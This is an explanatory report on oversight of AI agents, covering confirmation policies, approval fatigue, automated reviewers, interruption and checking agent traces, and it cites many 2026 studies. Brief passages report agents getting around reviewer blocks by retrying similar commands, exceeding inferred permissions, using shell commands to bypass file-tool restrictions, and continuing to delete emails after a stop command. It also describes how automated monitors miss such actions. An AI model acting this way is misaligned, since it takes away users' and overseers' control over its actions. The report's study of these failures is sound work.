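The test is different from the one in 2025, so a score of 94% doesn't prove that the newer models are better at asking for confirmation than ChatGPT agent was. The change to written policies made little visible difference to the scores, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 got the same results to the nearest percentage point. The main benefit of written policies is that OpenAI and developers can now change them.

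GPT-5.5 scored 98% on high-stakes communication, slightly below GPT-5.4's 100%. It failed to ask for confirmation as it should in about one case in 50, which matters if the message is a resignation or a reply to a lawyer. OpenAI gives no sample size alongside the scores, so the drop could be due to chance.

All these scores depend on OpenAI's policy on which actions need confirmation. If the policy doesn't cover consent to marketing emails, an agent can give that consent without asking on every site it visits and still score 100%.

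### Needless questions

An agent can also raise its recall by asking too often. An agent that asked before every action, even scrolling, would have a recall of 100%. Researchers can measure needless requests using *precision*, the share of the agent's requests that were necessary.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many needless requests, because most actions on a website are harmless. Suppose a booking takes 40 actions, five of which need confirmation. An agent with 91% recall asks for confirmation before 4.55 of those five on average. If it also asks before 5% of the 35 harmless actions, it adds 1.75 needless requests, which is more than a quarter of all its requests.

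OpenAI doesn't report precision for its confirmation scores. But for GPT-5.4, it measured a behaviour it calls "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". It took conversations typical of recent ChatGPT use, had the new model write a new last reply, and used software to label the result. In such a conversation, an unnecessary confirmation might be an offer to write a summary the user has just asked for.

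OpenAI lists this behaviour among its tests for deception and had already found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The test covers ChatGPT conversations in general, so it may not reflect how often an agent interrupts a booking. To measure that, OpenAI would need to count needless requests on the same tasks it uses to measure recall.

Model developers have a commercial reason to make agents ask fewer questions. OpenAI presents it as a strength that GPT-5.5 "asks for less guidance". The score for general confirmations didn't fall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI may have removed other questions without removing confirmations. The score for high-stakes messages was lower, which is less reassuring.

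### Does a confirmation policy prevent harm?

Recall measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, but it doesn't measure whether the task ends well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more direct test. OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email, sales and project management tools, and counted outcomes the user had not intended. Each model did the tasks with and without the written confirmation policy that users' agents have by default.

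The tasks were deliberately difficult. The instructions were ambiguous, several files or accounts looked alike, and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. These are the shares of unintended outcomes for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
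| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, which could be due to chance.

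Astra caused far fewer unintended outcomes even without the policy, so the policy had less to prevent. A better model may still need to ask, because in the simple rule greater capability lowers *p*, the chance of a mistake, but not *L*, the loss from one. If the agent were wrong about only 1% of €80 tickets, the average loss would still be €0.80 per ticket, four times the cost of asking in the example.

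The policy helped less with private data than with transactions. With Astra, it made no clear difference. This may be because disclosures are harder for an agent to recognise than purchases. A purchase usually ends with an obvious step, such as a click on "Pay", where the agent can stop. But an agent can disclose private data by sharing a folder that contains one confidential file or by typing too much into a form, and it may not realise that this step needs approval. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is the reason, but it would also explain why agents score so well on financial confirmations.

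### Agents that work without the user

The downside of asking for confirmation is harder to judge with dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, because the user may be away when a question arises. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and ranked it higher among the model's instructions than the equivalent policy in Codex, its coding agent. On a selection of the harder workplace tasks, dots caused severe unintended outcomes in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than the same model did in Codex.

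Before the launch, testers posed as colleagues, shops and other agents, and tried to get dots to disclose information or exceed their instructions. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how dots asked for approval. OpenAI changed the policy and repeated some of the tests. The changes dealt with the problems in the repeated tests, including tests where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

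A user's "never ask" instruction may not remove every safeguard. Keeping some makes sense when an attacker is trying to exploit a careless instruction, but it also means the user can't fully control when a dot will stop. A user who expects an overnight task to finish by morning may find the dot waiting for an answer.

An agent that works for days also has to notice when an earlier approval no longer applies. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks where something changed partway through, such as the user's permission or the scope of the work. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 where permission changed explicitly. The other four were ambiguous.

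Dots did worse when they had to work out the limits from context. In another test, a dot completed a series of related tasks, and what it was allowed to do changed between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI found moderate overreach in 8.6% of cases when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. The overreach included editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. Users may not object strongly to such actions, but an agent that treats an action as already permitted won't ask for confirmation.

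### Letting a second model decide

A second model can review the agent's actions without interrupting the user. OpenAI uses such a reviewer, called Auto-review, in Codex and has adapted it for dots. If Auto-review classifies an action as unsafe, it blocks the action and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

Asking for confirmation works only if the agent accepts a refusal. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. Astra made no such attempts. The same problem could arise when a user refuses a request. An agent denied permission to buy a ticket on one site might try another unless it understands that the refusal applies to every site.

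OpenAI tested Auto-review for both missed problems and excessive caution. To create unsafe cases, it edited records of dots its employees had used, making an action no longer permissible, for example by deleting the user's permission from a message. It made 30 cases for each of six kinds of problem, including spending money, sharing private data and deleting files. It also ran Auto-review on 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it would block ordinary work.

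Auto-review generally did well on the edited cases. It did somewhat worse when it was unclear from the record whether the user had authorised the action.

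## What people do with confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt stops a wrong action only if five things are true:

1. The prompt appears before the agent acts.
2. The person reads it.
3. It describes what will really happen.
4. The person can tell whether that is what they want.
5. If the person refuses, the action doesn't happen.

Confirmation recall measures only the first.

Most of the evidence on the other four comes from coding agents, which ask before running commands or changing files on a programmer's computer. These agents can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, and a command is often harder to understand than a price. People may well do better when an agent only occasionally asks them to approve a payment, such as for a flight.

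### Turning the prompts off

Users can stop the prompts from appearing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, including 158 with confirmed harm. In 105 of the reports, problems with the user's review contributed to the mishandling. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval of the agent's actions, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

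The reports show that people chose automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They can't show how risky that choice is, because people don't file reports about sessions that went well.

Automatic approval is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started with confirmation prompts bypassed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. This may be because they have learned to trust the agent or are tired of approving its actions.

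### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of confirmation prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reader will approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. When OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on requests that its own staff had approved in Codex, the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The reviewer is software, so boredom can't explain its approvals.

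Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they don't approve everything. Plans appear less often than commands and may be easier to judge. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for changes.

To tell careful approval from reflexive approval, researchers need a request that they know is wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

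Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits *approval fatigue*, in which people judge requests less carefully as the requests multiply. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even near the start.

The study used a test environment, so the testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the beginning. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check.

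People describe their own behavior more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

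Many people try to save their attention for important requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if they notice these requests, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An agent that offers a standing rule after the user has approved five similar requests could turn approvals given out of fatigue into a lasting permission.

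### How many requests can one person judge?

If people become less careful with every request, sending them more requests can make them less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who catches every wrong action up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, the chance of catching a wrong action at request number *n* is:

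chance = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25) for requests after the 25th, but never below 0.2

At the 45th request, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong actions. From the 65th onwards, the figure stays at 20%.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of which are wrong. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends the riskiest to the user. The ranking is good but not perfect, so some wrong actions rank low. The third column below uses Turan's curve and assumes the wrong actions are spread evenly among the requests. The last column replaces the curve with a rough version of Anthropic's results, in which the user catches 17% of wrong actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that.

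| Requests sent to the user | Wrong actions among them | Stopped, with Turan's curve | Stopped, with Anthropic's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

In this example, the user is best protected at about 40 requests. With too few, the user never sees some of the wrong actions, and with too many, the user sees them all but approves more of them.

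Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, dangerous actions went ahead 42% of the time when the software sent 64% of all actions for review, and 57% of the time when it sent every action.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't show where a real person's limit lies. The model also assumes a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. With Anthropic's much lower rates, protection still rises and then falls, but the user never stops more than about 1.5 of the ten wrong actions. Asking such a user less often would help little unless the requests also became easier to judge.

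### When the agent writes the prompt

Even a user who reads the prompt carefully can miss an error that it doesn't show. Suppose the user wants to fly to Lisbon this Friday, but the agent has selected Friday of next week. It asks, "Shall I book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday for €80?" The question doesn't give the date, so it seems to match the request, and the user approves.

The model that got the date wrong also wrote the confirmation question, so the question repeats the error. The question also omits anything the agent missed, such as the travel insurance if it was outside the screenshot. If the agent took the price from the search results, the question will give it as €80 even though the site is about to charge €98.

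Anthropic describes a case in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had asked "Cancel your job?", the user would probably have said yes without learning which job the agent had chosen, or that it might belong to a colleague.

Anthropic's automated check doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve an action it should block. In tests, the check was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions when it received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. When an agent writes a confirmation prompt, the person reading it relies on the kind of explanation that Anthropic withholds from the check.

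Showing the literal action in a confirmation prompt doesn't always help people understand what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Similarly, the effect of a request to "click Continue" depends on the page.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, propose a prompt for web agents that takes its facts from the pending action instead of the agent's description. It works in four steps:

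1. **Read the form.** Before a click that would submit something, ordinary code reads the form behind the button. It extracts the type of action, the site that will receive the data, and any recipient, amount or file.
2. **Compare it with the request.** The code marks the action as higher risk if the user never mentioned the amount or an outside recipient, or if the task didn't call for submitting anything.
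3. **Show the card.** The browser displays these facts in its own interface, outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default.
4. **Check again.** If the user approves, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones as the request leaves the browser. It cancels the action if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 with pages designed to cause a harmful action and 11 with legitimate tasks. These are the combined results for five models:

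| | No prompt | Ordinary prompt | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that went ahead | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 80% | 77% | 78% |

The ordinary prompt used wording from the button's label and prevented very little. The card stopped every harmful action without making legitimate tasks noticeably harder to complete.

The test used a simple program in place of human users, and the program refused every action that the card marked as higher risk. The 0% result therefore shows that the card flagged the harmful actions the agents attempted, but a tired person might still approve some of them.

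The card's risk rule would also work poorly for the Lisbon trip. The user asked for the cheapest flight without naming a price, so the card would flag any fare in the payment form, whether it was €80 or €98. People are likely to start ignoring a warning that appears on every normal purchase. The card would show the €98 total but wouldn't list the insurance separately, and it has no field for marketing consent.

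### Do people decide better with better prompts?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested different confirmation prompts on 80 volunteers, focusing on actions that look harmless until the user knows what came before. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoices.

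Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
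| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary showed that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instruction, so the volunteer still had to decide.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved the same number of requests with the summary as with the log alone, seven of 30.

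A good description improves people's decisions, but even when shown the facts and the consequence, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In Yan's experiment, people had also approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

The summaries in the study were accurate, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 107 of 120 violations. If it missed one in practice, the user could receive a clear and reassuring summary of an unsafe action. Hossain and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

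The fullest prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs €0.11 if the user's time is worth €24 an hour, as in the earlier example. Suppose 2% of ticket purchases are wrong and the fullest prompt stops an extra 31% of those mistakes, as it did in the study. It would then save an average of €0.49 on an €80 ticket and €0.09 on a €15 one, so it would be worth showing only for the €80 ticket.

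These estimated savings are optimistic, because people who know that half the requests are unsafe have much more reason to stay alert than people whose agent is right 98% of the time.

### After a refusal

A refusal, like a standing rule, fails if the agent can get the same result another way. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, restrictions on a coding agent's file tools didn't apply to the commands it could run, so it could use those commands to reach the same files.

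Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling the agent to look for a safer approach whenever an automated check blocks an action, and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do.

An agent also has to understand what the user objected to. If the user refuses to pay €98 for the Lisbon trip, they may want the same flight without insurance, a different flight, or no trip at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If the prompt has only a "Deny" button, the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to another request.

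### Checking whether reviewers are paying attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers and employers should measure the quality of human review instead of assuming it. They suggest several warning signs:

- the reviewer takes less time per decision but approves just as often
- they spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones
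- they disagree with the agent less and less
- they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise

A more direct method is to plant known errors among the requests and see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also propose limiting workload, such as through compulsory breaks and shifts that divide long or high-stakes tasks among several people.

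Many of these measures add work for people who already have too much. Planted errors add requests, and extra questions take time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0 with the fullest prompt. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behavior just to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

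The objection is strongest for someone using an agent at home, who has no colleague to take the next shift and may approve only a few purchases a week. One missed test would be weak evidence of how well they catch errors, since even a person who catches 60% of them misses two in five. A reliable measurement could require more fake purchases than real ones.

It is weaker against measures that need no extra effort from the user. Software can record decision times in the background, and an agent could postpone requests that aren't urgent after a run of very quick approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions into a single review. For the Lisbon trip, one prompt before payment could list the flight, the insurance and the marketing consent.

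Companies are also reducing the burden by letting software make more of the decisions. Anthropic made its automated check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI lets its automatic reviewer decide whether an agent may visit a new website, but the user must still approve access to apps on their computer.

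The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which a coding agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

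## Watching, interrupting and checking the agent's work

A person who watches the agent work, which is also called live supervision, can catch mistakes that confirmations and automated checks have missed. Watching prevents nothing unless the person acts. They can *interrupt* the agent, which means stopping it or sending it a new message mid-task, or they can take over the browser.

Suppose the agent puts a flight for the wrong Friday in the basket. A user who is watching can write "I meant this Friday" or take over and change the date before any money is spent. A review after the payment can't prevent the booking, but it may lead the user to cancel the insurance in time or write a better instruction for the next trip.

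### Watch mode and takeover in OpenAI's products

OpenAI's early agents had a *watch mode* meant to ensure that someone was supervising them. OpenAI required users to supervise Operator closely on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode came on when the agent was working in, for example, the user's bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI designed it to pause the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This could ensure that the user was present, but not that they understood what the agent was doing.

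When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, Willison complained that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be the user watching it carefully at all times. OpenAI's head of security published a fuller explanation of the company's defences the next day.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent (OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*) and scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 (OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). The company appears to have dropped watch mode from its current cloud browser, which is meant to keep working while the user is away. OpenAI doesn't mention the mode in its help page for that browser. Users can still choose to follow the agent and annotate pages in the desktop app's built-in browser.

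Operator asked users to take over when it needed a password or card details, and it took no screenshots while they typed. The cloud browser has a secure form for passwords, so users now take over mainly when the agent gets stuck. They can also ask for control at any time and receive a link, but in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over because the interface had frozen.

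Hiding the screen from the agent protects passwords, but it can also hide the user's corrections. If a user takes over, unticks the insurance box and moves to the next page, an agent that received no screenshots may have no record that the user rejected the insurance. It could add the insurance again if it later has to restart the booking.

### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when users choose to intervene. They recorded 20 people working with CowPilot, an open-source web agent that users can pause or override at any step. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, and the 400 recordings make up a dataset called CowCorpus. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

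People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, was repeating itself, or had ignored a requirement such as "under $100". Sometimes the site was too difficult for the agent, for example because it had a captcha. Some users stopped the agent to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

Other people discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent work. Someone might ask for toothpaste and not realise that they care about the brand until the agent starts choosing one. A rule that the agent must ask before every purchase would let them object, but only once the agent reached the checkout.

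Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

| Style | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They and the agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Almost never | | The agent does nearly everything |
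| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They give control back to the agent |

The sorting method produces as many groups as researchers request, and in this case they requested four. With only 20 people split among them, some groups must be very small, so these styles are better treated as a useful description of the participants than as four established types of user.

The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would step in. The test contained 251 steps, and users had stepped in at 37 of them. These counts are worked out from the scores that Guo and colleagues report:

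| Model | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 |

Training raised Gemma's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%. A program that never asks also scores 85.3%, because users let most steps pass. Before training, Gemma would have asked at almost nine steps in ten, so training mainly taught it to ask less. After training, half of its requests came at the right step, but it missed 29 of the 37 user interventions.

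PlowPilot, the version of CowPilot used in the live test, has a trained predictor and asks the user only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people tried it and rated effort, control, speed and whether the agent matched their preferences. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the original agent.

The comparison is weak, however. Only four of the 16 had used the original agent, and they were the four who accepted an invitation sent to all 20. The other 12 couldn't compare the two agents themselves, so the researchers compared their ratings with earlier scores from other people. The ratings also can't show whether PlowPilot prevented more mistakes.

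Even so, predicting when the user would step in helps with *p*, the chance that an action is wrong, whereas a fixed list of risky actions helps only with *L*, the loss if it is wrong. A prediction can prompt a question about the toothpaste before checkout, or when the agent is repeating steps without making progress, even if none of them is risky. Prediction can also adapt to the user. Versions trained on one style generally predicted that style best, except for the Takeover group, which had only 11 interventions in its data.

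But people intervene only when they notice something. If nobody in the recordings noticed a ticked insurance box, a model trained on them would learn to ignore it. Guo and colleagues had to leave out the hands-off users because they never intervened in the data, and a model that imitated those users would never ask for confirmation. The predictor missed 29 of 37 interventions, so a model like it could supplement a fixed rule to ask before payments but couldn't replace it.

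### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck, so the user doesn't have to watch it. Magentic-UI could ask for help in the experiment described earlier, where a simulated user with background notes raised its score from 30.3% to 51.9%. Mozannar and colleagues also tried a simulated user that had no notes but ran on a more capable model than the agent, which raised the score to 42.6%.

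Magentic-UI seldom asked for help. With the more capable user, it asked in 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times per task when it did. With the user who had notes, it asked in 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times per task when it did.

With the more capable user, the agent got about 20 more of the 162 questions right but asked for help on only about seven, so these requests can't explain most of the improvement. The experiment therefore shows the value of an informed partner more than the value of asking when stuck. An agent also won't ask for help if it is confident about the wrong date.

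### Changing a request halfway through

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could interrupt the agent at any point and it would continue with the new information, without losing its progress. Sometimes, though, the agent needs to undo some of that progress. For example, if the user writes "make it Saturday" when a Friday flight is already in the basket, the agent has to replace that flight.

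In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond when a user sends a new message mid-task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model split each task into a first request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Together, the two parts meant the same as the original task, so the researchers could check the result against the original answer. The later message arrived about 60% of the way through the agent's work.

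Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It completed 55% of tasks when the message added a requirement, compared with 13% when it never received the message. When the message corrected a mistake, the figures were 54% and 2%. The weakest model completed under a quarter of the tasks with an added requirement. The message made less difference when it withdrew a detail, because agents often reached the right result without it.

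When agents succeeded after the message, they usually did so within about ten actions. For each model, an added requirement made the agent fail between one and five tasks that it would otherwise have completed.

The comparison runs received only the first request, so the results don't show how many of the failures, if any, would have happened even if the agent had known everything from the start. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

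In one of the failures, a user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to a university, and the agent entered a starting point on the map site. The user then wrote that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" box, so it reported times for the wrong route. The agent that succeeded on this task changed the box and had the site recalculate the route.

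On the Lisbon site, the first kind of agent could reply "Of course, Saturday" and then pay for the Friday flight. A user who interrupts should therefore check that the page has changed rather than rely on the agent's reply.

InterruptBench doesn't test the simplest interruption, a command to stop. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she typed a stop command, so a stop button needs to be built into the software that carries out the actions and work whether or not the model follows the command.

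### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, eight participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later rather than watch it.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, which lists the agent's steps and reasons next to screenshots. Participants ran the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks described earlier, and could correct the agent or try again. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the tuna recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium prices.

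In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items going into the basket. The participant read and believed this, but the basket contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and checked further only if something seemed odd. Some didn't check even when they had doubts. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site.

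For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes.
- A cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. The ordinary trace remained available.

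| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences, but participants' comments suggest a reason for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence, such as "search, filter, compare", without showing that the agent set the wrong filter.

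The specification took the longest, and some people found it hard to connect to what the agent had done. But participants liked its list of assumptions, which could reveal choices that weren't in the request. For the Lisbon trip, the list might include the agent's assumption of a one-way ticket without a suitcase.

### Faster checks and more confidence

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had failed to find the information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted the requirement. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant highlighted text and screenshots.

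Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which shows how large a difference is compared with the normal variation between results. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread, and then corrects for small samples. For the time people took when they correctly spotted an error, the calculation is:

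(230 − 271 seconds) ÷ 62 seconds ≈ −0.66

The correction brings this to −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
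| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

If the results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means a typical check with the new interface was faster than about 74% of checks with the ordinary trace. A *g* of 0.85 means a typical person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the ordinary trace.

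The study was too small to be conclusive on any of these measures. The first three intervals include zero, so those results are compatible with no difference, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The accuracy result is even less encouraging than it looks, because the reported averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

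The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. They came from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the user saw a tick, as if the requirement had been checked.

### Returning to the pages the agent used

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that takes the user back to the web pages behind an agent's answer. A language model reads the agent's log and picks out the pages the answer depends on. The system then opens them as live pages, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

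In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in nearby Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page and change it there. The page keeps the student filter and price sorting, so the user gets the correct list without starting over.

To find out how much of a log is needed to check an agent's answer, the researchers labelled 96 recorded tasks, which contained 1,177 steps and 497 page visits. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the page visits were needed. HANSEL found 86% of the necessary pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were necessary. It sometimes mistook the agent's reasoning for text on the page.

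Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an interface that linked to the agent's sources. Both interfaces included the full trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer instead of just judging the agent's.

HANSEL's results look better than those of the trace study, but the pattern is similar. Some of the figures for the trace study are worked out from its reported averages:

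| | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct response | 232 seconds | 217 seconds | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct responses | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Agent's errors caught or corrected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

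In both studies, people worked faster and felt more confident, but neither showed a reliable improvement in accuracy. HANSEL's time saving was statistically significant, while the trace study's could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that HANSEL gave people less to read. The other interface added a summary, requirements and assumptions to a trace that participants already found too long. HANSEL showed an average of 2.4 pages per task, and people rarely needed the underlying trace.

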